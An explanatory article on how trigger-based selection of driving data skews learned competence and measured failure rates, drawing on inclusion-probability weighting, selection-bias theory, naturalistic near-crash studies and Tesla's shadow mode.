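# Trigger-based selection of training and evaluation data, and how it skews learned safety behavior

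## What a trigger is and how it can mislead

In self-driving cars and other deployed AI systems, a trigger is a rule or small model that determines which events the system's makers record, label or train on. One trigger might fire when a driver brakes hard, another when the car's cameras detect an animal on the road. The makers keep little or no data from driving that sets off no trigger. Companies that run language models have far more conversations than anyone could read, so they similarly use classifiers to pick out the ones that seem to need attention.

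Engineers train the next version of the system on the events the trigger keeps, and they often use the same events to estimate its failure rate. The mix of logged events differs from the target distribution, the mix of situations the system meets in real use. This is largely the purpose of a trigger, since ordinary driving contains few of the hazards a car most needs to handle. But the difference can leave a system trained to handle some dangers and not others. It can also make the measured risk, the failure or crash rate computed from the recorded data, very different from the true rate.

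### Why fleets discard most of what they sense

Much of the volume comes from lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings in three dimensions with laser pulses. A single 128-beam lidar produces more than 2.6 million points per second, and Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi carries four lidars. In *Been There, Scanned That*, Khalid, Maurya and colleagues (2025) estimated that each vehicle generates 22 terabytes of lidar data in ten hours of operation. Uploading that much data over fast WiFi would take nearly 40 hours, so the backlog would grow every day. Storing the data at standard cloud prices would cost over $10,000 a month for one vehicle and well over $17 million a year for a fleet of a hundred. According to the survey *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), wireless links cannot carry continuous high-rate sensor streams, so the constraint is tighter on the road.

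Khalid and colleagues built a compression method that stores only the differences from earlier scans of the same streets. It shrinks lidar data by a factor of 210 with a reconstruction error under 15 centimeters, which would reduce 22 terabytes to about 105 gigabytes. Labeling still takes time and money, though, and most of the archive would be repetitive, because common scenarios dominate driving data while novel or dangerous ones are sparse, as Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Big Data to Fast Data*. A fleet with cheap storage would still have to choose what to label and train on, and a trigger used at that later stage skews the data just as one in the car does. The only gain is that engineers could go back for data they had passed over.

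### One event, from sensor to test set

James Philbin, vice president of autonomy and AI at the electric-car maker Rivian, described the company's pipeline in some detail at a Rivian event in December 2025. Coconote has a transcript.

Suppose a deer steps onto the road. The car's cameras and radar feed a neural network that estimates the objects around the car, the local map and the paths the car could take. Trigger code runs on the network's output, and Philbin mentioned large animals in the road as one trigger case. When the trigger fires, the recorder captures all the sensor data from before and after the event, then tags, compresses and uploads it. Rivian organizes and labels the recordings automatically in the cloud, using large models that would be too slow to run in the car. Engineers can then train on the deer recording, add it to an evaluation set or replay it in a simulator. Each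 new release is tested on millions of simulated miles of real-world scenarios before it ships.

The rest of that evening's drive was not saved. "The vast majority of boring driving data is never captured," said Philbin, who correctly described this as efficient.

If the network fails to detect the deer, the animal trigger cannot fire, because it depends on the network's output. Rivian also runs a more general trigger, which fires when the path the human drove diverges from the path the model predicted. If the driver swerved, that trigger may save the event. If the deer turned back and the driver did nothing unusual, no trigger fires and the car keeps no recording. This unlogged failure will be missing from both the training set and the test set.

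Rivian's engineers can send new triggers to customers' cars at any time, outside the regular software updates. *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (Niu and Gaikaiwari, 2025), a patent assigned to GM Cruise, likewise describes a system that receives its triggers from a fleet management system. Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, spoke of a "carefully designed data policy" that identifies "important and interesting events" (Fortune, 2025). The dataset therefore depends on someone's view of what is interesting, and that view changes. If engineers search for a scenario in March and lose interest in it by June, it will look common in the spring and rare in the summer, regardless of how often it occurred on the roads.

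### Kinds of trigger

Reis and colleagues, at the FZI research center in Karlsruhe, classify triggers by the information they use. A data-intrinsic trigger uses only the event and returns yes or no. It may be rule-based, semantic or error-based.

A rule-based trigger applies logical conditions, such as a crash recorder's thresholds, to raw signals. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner, 2026) implements two examples. One computes a road-roughness score from vibrations measured by the car's motion sensor. The other, "Brake + Dark", combines braking with low average brightness in the front camera's image.

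Semantic triggers use concepts a person would recognize, such as "bicycle". Bally and colleagues also built one of these, which saves a frame if an object detector finds a person, a bicycle or another chosen object with confidence above a set threshold. This is awkwardly circular, because a pedestrian the detector barely registers falls below the threshold, even though a detector could learn a good deal from that image.

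Error-based triggers fire on a gap between expected and observed behavior. Examples include on-board diagnostics and shadow mode, in which a model runs in a vehicle without controlling it so that engineers can compare its output with what happens. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for improving driving models in the CARLA simulator, gives unusually exact conditions. Its triggers include collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and lane departures, and the recorder keeps two seconds from before the correction begins and two from after. Another trigger fires when the predicted time to collision, even with emergency braking, drops below one second. A further trigger fires when a car has moved at less than 0.1 meters per second for 200 frames while persistently disagreeing with an expert model. Because a stuck car hits nothing and commits no listed infraction, someone had to anticipate this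 failure and write a separate condition for it.

Dataset-specific triggers compare an event with the data already collected and return a score. The thousandth sunny highway merge should score low and the first merge in a snowstorm high. Most existing versions are anomaly detectors, and Reis and colleagues note that these usually define "normal" from a historical dataset and keep that definition fixed until the next retraining. They propose a closed loop in which the car keeps a running estimate of what the dataset contains, compares it with a target composition, and records a new sample if it would narrow the gap. This should give better-balanced training sets. It also makes the chance of recording an event depend on when the event occurs, so estimating a failure rate from such data will require knowing the state of the dataset at each decision.

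Language models now write triggers too. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, had a model translate plain requests, such as one for pedestrians in snow, into a restricted programming language built from simple tests like "detect a person" or "count more than five". They tried fourteen requests on 35 hand-labeled street images. The resulting triggers caught 66% of the images they should have caught, a measure called recall. Code that the same model wrote without the restriction caught 76%, and a vision-language model judging each image directly caught 75%. The restricted triggers ran faster and varied less when the team generated them twice. Thirty-five images are too few to rank the methods with any confidence, but all three missed at least 24% of the images they should have caught. The team attributes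 detection performance mainly to the underlying vision models, which suggests that the missed images are of a particular kind rather than a random subset.

### Inclusion probability

Survey statisticians have a name for the chance that a given unit ends up in a sample: its inclusion probability. For a trigger, write p(x) for the chance that an event of kind x ends up in the dataset, and loss(x) for the cost of the system's behavior in that event, which in the simplest case is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is E[loss(x)], the average over the target distribution. Each kind of event appears in the log in proportion to how often it happens multiplied by p(x), so the average over the logged data is

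E[p(x) · loss(x)] / E[p(x)].

The denominator is the share of all driving that the fleet records. If p(x) is the same for every event, it cancels, and the average over the log is correct. If p(x) tends to be higher where the loss is higher, as with any trigger that detects trouble, that average is too high.

The standard remedy goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It multiplies each logged event's loss by 1/p(x), known in machine learning as an importance weight, then divides the sum of the weighted losses by the total number of events, logged or not. An event that had a one-in-twenty chance of being logged therefore counts as twenty events. Because each event is logged with probability p(x) and counts 1/p(x) times when it is, its expected contribution to the sum is its own loss, and the expected value of the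 estimate is the true average loss. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) extends this result to a classifier's error rate.

The argument requires p(x) to be above zero for every event. Events with p(x) = 0 are never logged, so they can't be weighted, and the weighted average omits their loss. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) describes two common causes. One is undercoverage, as when a web survey misses households without internet. The other is cut-off sampling, which deliberately excludes units beyond some threshold. A fleet whose only trigger is a braking threshold practices cut-off sampling. Events just under the threshold have zero probability of being logged, no matter how many miles the fleet drives.

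### A million driving segments

A hypothetical fleet drives a million segments, and the system fails in 2,000 of them. Half of these are loud failures, in which the car or its driver brakes hard. The other half are quiet. Nobody brakes when, for example, the car drifts over a line beside an empty lane or passes too close to a cyclist. The fleet logs 5,000 segments.

| Kind of segment | Driven | Logged | Inclusion probability | Weight | Weighted total |
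|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| Quiet failure | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary driving | 998,000 | 4,050 | 0.0041 | 246 | 998,000 |

Failures make up 0.2% of the driving but 19% of the log. The formula gives the same 19%, since E[p(x) · loss(x)] is 950 per million and E[p(x)] is 5,000 per million. One kind of failure appears 18 times as often as the other in the log, although the two are equally common in the driving. Weighting corrects both the failure rate and this ratio, and it recovers the full count of 2,000 failures.

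The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but *Worth Weighting* (2017) explains that it is highly variable because units with a small chance of selection carry large weights. If the trigger catches quiet failures independently of one another, the number in the log will typically vary by about 7 around 50. The estimate of their total will vary by about 140 around 1,000, compared with about 10 for the estimated total of loud failures. If the inclusion probability of quiet failures were one in a thousand, the log would hold one of them on average but none about 37% of the time, so a very small p(x) is hard to tell from zero.

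In practice, the fleet does not have the "Driven" column. Its engineers see 50 quiet failures and cannot tell from the log that the trigger missed 950 others. To find out, they need data collected independently of the trigger, most simply a random sample of the driving, called a random baseline. A 1% baseline would give every segment an inclusion probability of at least 0.01, which removes the zeros. It would also mean storing 10,000 more segments, twice the size of the triggered log, to obtain about ten quiet failures. Even a correct total does not show whether the 50 failures the trigger caught resemble the 950 it missed. If it caught the 50 most dramatic ones, weighting each by twenty would correct the count but still overstate how dramatic quiet failures usually are.

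If the trigger misses every quiet failure, the log holds 900 failures, weighting turns them into 1,000, and the estimated failure rate is 0.1%, half the true rate. The weights now add up to 999,000 segments instead of a million, but nobody would notice the shortfall, because the ordinary segments carry weights of about 246 each and chance alone moves their weighted total by about 16,000.

### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

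A trigger that fires on darkness and one that fires on hard braking both distort the log, but they affect a model trained on it differently. Economists encountered the underlying problem first, in surveys where people in effect select themselves into the sample. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (James Heckman, 1979) proposed a two-stage correction for regression analysis, which estimates the probability that an observation enters the sample and then uses that estimate to correct the model.

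Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, put the problem in machine-learning terms. Let x be the input, y the label or outcome, and s = 1 if the example enters the sample. Selection may depend on x only, on y only, on both, or on neither, in which case the sample is random.

A trigger that fires on darkness selects on inputs. The log holds too many night scenes, but among scenes that look alike the outcomes keep their true proportions, or in symbols P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x). Zadrozny showed that learners which model P(y | x) directly, such as logistic regression, still reach the right answer with enough data, provided that every x has some chance of selection. Selection misleads learners that also depend on how often each input occurs. In one experiment, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter a training set.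 Logistic regression's handicap shrank as the biased set grew, while the error of naive Bayes, a simpler probabilistic method, increased. Decision trees did well, although the theory had classed them as vulnerable to this bias. The favorable results assume a model flexible enough to fit the true relationship and plenty of data, including for inputs that rarely fire the trigger.

Selecting drives by hard braking is at least partly selection on outcomes, because the braking is often a consequence of the failure. At a junction where traffic and light are the same every day, passes that end in hard braking enter the log and uneventful ones mostly do not, so a model that estimates danger from the log will overestimate the junction's danger. A junction where the typical failure is quiet, with no hard braking, will look safer by comparison than it is. Collecting more data the same way does not help.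 Methods exist for correcting selection that depends on the label alone, but when selection depends on both the inputs and the label, Zadrozny saw no hope of learning the right relationship unless the variables that control selection are available for every example, including the unselected ones. A fleet could meet this condition for braking by recording deceleration on every drive, which takes up almost no storage compared with lidar, but quiet failures have no comparable signal to record.

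Skewed selection is a bigger problem for testing than for training, because a failure rate is an average over all inputs and so shifts with the mix of inputs, whatever kind of model is tested. Zadrozny concluded that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the learning, and demonstrated the correction on records of donations to a charity. The average gift was 15.62, and richer donors tended to give more. Zadrozny selected people in the four lower income groups with probability 0.3 and people in the four higher ones with probability 0.9, and repeated the selection a thousand times. The plain average of the selected gifts was consistently too high. The average weighted to correct for the selection centered on 15.62, with slightly more spread. Knowing the exact selection probabilities helped. They are also known in importance sampling, where engineers deliberately choose a skewed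 p(x) and correct for it with weights.

### Skewed competence and skewed measured risk

The million segments show two separate effects. One is skewed competence, which is uneven skill caused by an uneven supply of training examples. The log contains 18 loud failures for every quiet one, so a model trained on it will probably get better at avoiding the loud ones. For training, though, a biased trigger can be better than a random sample of the same size, even on the events it mostly misses. The triggered log contains 50 quiet failures, whereas a random sample of 5,000 segments would contain about five. The trigger loses this advantage when p(x) is at or near zero.

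Skewed measured risk is the difference between the failure rate in the recorded data and the rate on the road. The recorded rate can be too high or too low. Here the raw log gives a rate of 19%, nearly a hundred times the true value, while the weighted log without quiet failures gives half the true value.

The two effects compound when a company uses the same log to improve a system and to check the improvement. Suppose the next version of the software eliminates 90% of the loud failures but only 10% of the quiet ones, because it had fewer quiet examples to learn from. Another million segments then contain 100 loud and 900 quiet failures, half the previous total. With the trigger unchanged, logged failures fall from 950 to 135, which looks like an 86% improvement. Weighting the logged events correctly would give the true figure of 50%. If the trigger never catches quiet failures and training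 leaves them untouched, logged failures fall by 90% while actual failures fall by 45%, and no weighting of the logged events can reveal the difference.

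## Hard-braking triggers in the study of near-crashes

Traffic-safety researchers have used triggers since at least the early 2000s. In a naturalistic driving study, they fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record ordinary trips for months. Even a large study captures few crashes, so researchers also look for near-crashes, events in which someone needed a rapid evasive maneuver to avoid a crash. They find most of these by searching the recordings for hard braking and other abrupt movements.

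The cars in the two American studies described here recorded continuously. The triggers only determined which moments people watched and labeled, so the events the triggers missed are still in the archive. This makes it easier to learn what a hard-braking trigger leaves out than with a fleet that keeps only the data its triggers select.

### Searching the recordings

For the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed 100 cars around Washington, D.C., for about a year. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) reports that the cars produced more than six terabytes of video, too much for the staff to watch. One trigger flagged video for review when a car sped up or slowed down at 0.6 g or more, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Braking of 0.4 g was enough if the car was also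 close behind another vehicle and less than four seconds from hitting it. The team set its thresholds low because it preferred false alarms to missed events. Reviewers checked more than 110,000 triggers and confirmed 10,548 events, most of them minor. Guo and colleagues had 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes to analyze.

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran a much larger study between 2010 and 2013. It covered about 3,400 drivers at six US sites and yielded 5,512,900 usable trip files, each usually holding one whole trip. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports how a dozen triggers performed on these files, and the table gives six of them. A "lesser conflict" is an event that called for an evasive maneuver but not a rapid one, and "valid" is the share of a trigger's activations that reviewers confirmed as a crash,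 near-crash or lesser conflict.

| Trigger | Fires at | Crashes | Near-crashes | Lesser conflicts | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.65 g | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Freeway braking | 0.3 g, on freeways only | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Forward acceleration | 0.5 g | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
| Evasive steering | Lateral acceleration changing by over 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |
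| Swerve | Rule described below | 32 | 17 | 28 | <1% |

A car braking at 0.65 g loses about 14 miles per hour every second. The swerve trigger measures how quickly the car's rate of turning changes. It fires if this measurement exceeds 15 degrees per second squared in one direction and then the other within two seconds, while the car is traveling at least 11 miles per hour.

Trained reviewers checked the candidates on video, starting with the most violent movements, and viewed parts of about 6.7% of the trip files. This review, drivers' reports and a few other sources yielded 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. The crashes include 637 low-risk tire strikes, such as clipping a curb in a tight turn. Of all the crashes, Hankey and colleagues thought only 271 were likely to have been serious enough to report to the police.

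### What the hit rate leaves out

The table counts triggers, and one event can set off several. A driver who brakes hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes adds to both the braking row and the anti-lock row, so the rows can't be added up to get the number of events. The braking row alone lists 3,950 near-crashes, more than the whole database contains, so it probably counts some events more than once.

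Braking was by far the most efficient automatic trigger, with 22% of its activations valid. About half of those valid activations were lesser conflicts, so roughly one in nine of all braking activations pointed to a crash or near-crash. The 22% figure measures only how much viewing time the trigger wasted, not how many events it missed or what kind they were.

The triggers also differed widely in their mix of crashes and near-crashes. The braking trigger detected about six near-crashes for every crash, while the lateral acceleration trigger detected three crashes for every near-crash, and the evasive steering trigger detected nearly seven crashes for every near-crash. A team that kept only braking, the most efficient trigger, would build a dataset mostly of drivers who braked in time.

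Hankey and colleagues expected many more events to remain undetected in the archive, especially near-crashes. Since reviewers had started with the strongest signals, the missing crashes are probably mild. The missing near-crashes may not be, because the danger in a near-crash is less closely tied to how violently the car moves. If another vehicle almost hits the side of a volunteer's car, the volunteer may neither brake nor swerve. Such an event might be detected only if the volunteer pressed the button installed in the study's cars for flagging incidents.

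### Hazards that nobody reacts to

Suppose two drivers are looking at their phones as the traffic ahead slows down. One looks up late, brakes at 0.7 g and stops a few feet short, which counts as a near-crash. The other never looks up, and crashes unless the traffic starts moving again in time. If it does, the driver carries on, unaware of the danger, and the database has no record of the event.

A lower threshold would still miss the second driver's escape because there was no braking to detect. Perfect video review would also miss it, because a near-crash by definition requires someone to make an evasive maneuver. The inclusion probability of such an escape, in the previous section's terms, is therefore zero.

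In the 100-Car data, Guo and colleagues counted 377 near-crashes in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, and the driver reacted in every one. Of the 14 crashes of this type for which they knew the driver's response, nine involved no reaction. Across all types of conflict, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. Most of the near-crashes without a reaction involved a vehicle coming up from behind, where the other driver could brake.

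Some situations produced almost only crashes or almost only near-crashes. Coming up behind a slower vehicle moving at constant speed led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes. Reversing led to three crashes and no near-crashes, probably because a near miss at such low speed is hard to recognize.

The study also had forward and rear triggers based on time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as they were. Both still depended on a driver doing something abrupt. The forward trigger also required acceleration or braking of at least 0.4 g, and the rear trigger required the following vehicle to change speed at more than 0.3 g. Time to collision alone could, in principle, detect a hazard that the driver had not noticed.

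### Near-crashes as a substitute for crashes

Guo and colleagues knew that crashes and near-crashes differed in this way. They wanted to know whether near-crashes could still help to identify what makes driving dangerous, given that 69 crashes are too few for most analyses. Their measure of danger was the odds ratio. Let A be the number of crashes in which a factor such as drowsiness was present and B the number in which it was absent, and let C and D be the same counts for randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. The odds ratio is

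(A × D) / (B × C).

A ratio of 1 means the factor is equally common in crashes and in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, a ratio of 4 means roughly four times the risk.

If there are λ near-crashes for every crash, both with the factor and without it, adding the near-crashes to the crashes multiplies both A and B by 1 + λ. This multiplier cancels in the odds ratio, which stays the same. The confidence interval narrows because the variance of the log odds ratio, 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D, falls as A and B grow.

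Guo and colleagues used an invented example to show what happens when λ varies. The driver is distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and in 50 of 150 ordinary moments, so the odds ratio is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.35 to 11.79. Adding 45 near-crashes in the same proportions narrows the interval to between 2.13 and 7.52. But if only 15 of the 45 involve distraction, the odds ratio drops to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant. The analysis then misses a real danger because distraction is less common in the near-crashes than in the crashes.

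The actual results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses, fell between these extremes.

| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distraction | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
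| No daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

Every interval narrowed and every estimate fell. Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes are useful in small studies and give conservative results, meaning that a factor found to be dangerous is at least as dangerous as estimated.

The lower estimates make sense because there were 11 near-crashes for each crash, so the combined figures mostly describe near-crashes. Drivers were drowsy in 20% of the crashes but only 13% of the near-crashes, which is expected if drowsy people are slower to take evasive action. Evasive maneuvers are also more likely to fail on slippery roads. Snowy roads had four crashes and four near-crashes, compared with 51 crashes and 654 near-crashes on dry roads.

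The claim that the bias is always in the safe direction is weaker. It rests on five factors in one study, and the study's traffic counts contradict it. Free-flowing traffic had 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes, while denser traffic that was still flowing steadily had 7 crashes and 191 near-crashes. Adding near-crashes to the crash counts makes the estimated risk of denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, about four times as high as the estimate from crashes alone. This happens because denser traffic gives drivers more to brake for, though the exact factor is uncertain with only seven crashes.

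Guo and colleagues also reported that the numbers of crashes and near-crashes rose together across conditions, with an R-squared of 0.99 for both weather and road surface, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Almost any two kinds of driving event would fit this closely, because most driving takes place in clear weather on dry roads. The fit for road surface was this close even though the ratio of crashes to near-crashes was about 13 times as high on snow as on dry roads.

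Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) put the same data through a more demanding test in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*. They used extreme-value statistics, methods for studying the largest or smallest values in a dataset, to develop two ways of measuring the bias that selecting near-crashes introduces. Both showed a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the volunteer's car struck the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which it almost did.

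Surprisingly, they concluded that the crashes, not the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. Guo and colleagues' severity counts suggest why. Of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, 11 were never reported to the police, and six of those 11 were low-force contacts. Near-crashes at speed may have more in common with serious collisions than these low-force contacts do, but the 100-Car study contains too few serious collisions to test this.

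### The objection from truck studies

Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety consultant, thinks triggered events should be compared only with serious crashes. Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity* reports that crashes that kill or clearly injure someone make up 11% of police-reported truck crashes but 80 to 90% of the harm. It compares 915 triggered events from a truck study with these serious crashes, using data from a nationally representative investigation. The truck driver made no avoidance maneuver in 1.5% of the events and 43.8% of the crashes. A sleeping truck driver was the main cause of one event (0.1%) and 3.8% of the crashes.

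Researchers have used the rate of triggered events to study fatigue and the legal limits on truckers' working hours. Knipling (2015), in slides also titled *Naturalistic Driving Events*, plotted event rates from one such study by hour of the day. The rates correlated at −0.58 with fatal fatigue-related crashes and at +0.83 with national traffic density. The events were rarest before dawn, when drivers are most likely to fall asleep and crash, so using them to measure fatigue would make the most dangerous hours look like the safest. The braking trigger in that study fired at only 0.35 g, about half the SHRP 2 threshold, so a more sensitive trigger did not solve the problem.

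Knipling and Guo's team disagree about whether the driver's reaction is one of the causes of a crash. Guo's team holds that the causes are the conditions that create the danger, and that the reaction only determines the outcome. Knipling objects that investigators attribute about 65% of truck drivers' known critical errors to categories that involve an absent or faulty reaction, such as being asleep, failing to see a hazard or oversteering. The disagreement matters little to people using the data, because the reaction affects which events enter the dataset whether or not it is called a cause. Any factor that affects reactions will therefore be over- or underrepresented there.

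Knipling accepts narrower uses of triggered events, such as studying hard braking to learn about forward collisions in traffic. For wider uses, Knipling proposes sorting serious crashes by features such as location, scenario and time of day, then weighting the triggered events to match that mix. Like weighting by inverse inclusion probability, this works poorly when the triggered events include few or no examples of some kinds of crash. The single sleeping driver among the 915 events would have to count about 35 times to match the crash data, and any conclusion about sleeping drivers would rest on that one person.

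### From near misses to crash rates

Recent work tries to estimate crash risk from more frequent warning signs. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking with police-reported crashes on individual road segments in California and Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, and segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the team adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years had a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

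This is good evidence that hard braking can help locate dangerous roads, but it is harder to estimate crash rates from it because the relationship differs between states. The model relates crashes to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap. They also compared recent braking with crashes from earlier years, so their results apply only to road features that change slowly.

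Extreme-value models attempt the conversion directly. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the first concrete model of this kind for traffic. The block maxima version takes the most dangerous moment in each stretch of data, such as the shortest time to collision in each encounter between two cars. The peaks over threshold version uses every moment beyond a chosen level of danger. The analyst fits a curve to these extremes and extends it to a time to collision of zero.

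For block maxima, the curve has three parameters: m, which locates the typical shortest time to collision, σ, which describes the spread, and ξ, which sets the shape of the tail. The estimated chance that an encounter ends in a crash is

1 − exp(−[1 + ξm/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

With m at 2 seconds and σ at 0.4 seconds, the formula gives about one crash per 1,000 encounters if ξ is −0.1. The estimate rises to about one in 150 as ξ approaches 0, and falls to zero at −0.2, where a crash is impossible under the model. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which the analyst has to infer from encounters in which nobody crashed.

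Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied the block-maxima approach to 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using vehicle movements recorded by self-driving cars. They represented each vehicle as a rectangle and projected its path forward, assuming constant acceleration and steering. They counted a near miss when the projected rectangle touched another vehicle, a curb or a median. This definition doesn't require anyone to brake, so it can include near misses that the driver didn't notice.

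Their model scored 0.89 for encounters between vehicles on open stretches of road and 0.75 for encounters with curbs and medians at intersections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the "crash-occurrence risk" it estimates is the probability that the time to collision falls below a critical value. A high score shows that the model ranks dangerous moments well, which is easier than predicting how many crashes will happen. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, that no single stand-in for crashes is valid in every situation. The simplest form of time to collision, for example, suits cars following one another but not cars whose paths cross.

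All these extrapolations assume that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. If near misses come mainly from attentive drivers who brake late, and crashes from drivers who don't brake at all, the curve is fitted to the first group but used to predict the second. Jonasson and Rootzén found a severe mismatch in rear-end events, which suggests that this can happen.

Researchers can add real crashes from other sources instead of extrapolating. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation*, studied how the struck vehicle moves before a rear-end crash. They had usable recordings of 171 near-crashes and 83 crashes from SHRP 2, only 20 of them severe. They added 49 severe crashes from a national sample limited to crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. That sample is as skewed toward severe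 crashes as SHRP 2 is toward mild events, and together they covered the full range of severity.

### Random baselines

Triggered events can't show how common a behavior is in ordinary driving. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking the mirrors, which drivers do so constantly that they will often have done it just before a crash. Someone who looked only at crashes might think it was a cause. The SHRP 2 team therefore drew 20,000 random baselines, each a short stretch of driving. Every driver contributed at least one, and the number per driver was proportional to time spent driving above 5 miles per hour. The baselines provide C and D in the odds ratio.

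A baseline has to be independent of the events it is compared with. The first 100-Car baseline included more samples from cars that were likely to be involved in crashes, which would make risky drivers' habits look more typical than they were. Guo and colleagues used a new baseline of 17,344 samples, allotted by hours driven.

Baselines of this size are little use for finding missed events. SHRP 2 has about one known near-crash per 2,000 trip files, so even 20,000 whole trips would contain only about ten, and each baseline covers only a small part of a trip. Reviewers sometimes found an undetected event while labeling a baseline, but far too rarely to measure how many the triggers had missed.

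The baselines are also a random sample only of driving by people who volunteered at six sites. Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, treat the SHRP 2 drivers as a sample with unknown inclusion probabilities, which they estimate by comparing the volunteers with people in a properly drawn survey. Their method assumes that every kind of driver in the population had some chance of taking part, and that the characteristics measured in both groups account for any link between volunteering and crashing. If unusually careful people volunteered and nothing in the survey measures carefulness, the method will not correct for that difference.

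### Counting missed events with two triggers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same arithmetic works for triggers. Suppose that trigger A finds 600 events, trigger B finds 400, and 200 of these are the same events. B found 200 of A's 600, or one third. If B finds a third of all events, its 400 imply a total of 1,200. In general, the estimate is

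(events found by A × events found by B) / events found by both.

Together, the two triggers found 800 different events, so about 400 remain undiscovered. Reviewers can get this estimate without watching more video.

The calculation assumes that an event caught by A is no more likely than any other to be caught by B. Two triggers that both respond to hard braking violate this assumption. Suppose there are actually 2,000 events, of which 1,200 involve hard braking. A catches half of those 1,200 and B catches a third, independently of each other, and neither catches any of the other 800. The counts are again 600, 400 and 200, so the estimate is again 1,200, and it would stay 1,200 no matter how many events without hard braking there were. The estimate can also be too high. If A responds to braking and B to swerving, and drivers tend to do one or the other, few events will be caught by both,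 which inflates the estimate.

The best pair of triggers would therefore detect danger by unrelated means. Researchers can look for such pairs in the SHRP 2 database, which records the methods that found, or could have found, each event. Braking and the incident button both depend on the driver noticing the hazard, even though one relies on the car's movement and the other on the driver's judgment. A driver who never noticed the hazard will neither brake nor press the button, so the estimate would leave out those cases. Hankey and colleagues recommended adding triggers based on the cars' forward radar. A radar trigger that fired on distance and closing speed alone could catch some of these cases, if the hazard was in front of the car.

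## Tesla's fleet triggers and shadow mode

The naturalistic driving studies kept whole trips, so researchers can still search them for events their triggers missed. Tesla cannot do this, because its cars upload only a tiny part of what their cameras record. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a February 2026 talk, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, estimated that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day. He called most of it boring and said that collecting everything and filtering it later would be "a tremendous waste of resources".

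Tesla uses the selected data to train Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. Outsiders know about the selection mainly from engineers' talks, a patent, and accounts from current and former employees.

### Shadow mode in 2019

In 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, used the term "shadow mode" to describe comparing human drivers with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The car would log what Autopilot would have done. If the car crashed, Tesla could check whether Autopilot would have avoided the crash.

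CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained at the April 2019 event how the company finds a network's inaccuracies, trains on them and runs the system in shadow mode. One example was a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in.

In shadow mode, the network predicts whether another car will cut in, but the customer's car doesn't act on the prediction. A few seconds later, another program checks whether the other car has moved into the lane ahead. The customer's car flags the case for upload if the network predicted a cut-in that never happened or failed to predict one that did. Engineers retrain the network on these cases, send the new version out in shadow mode and repeat the process until they trust the network enough to let cars act on its predictions.

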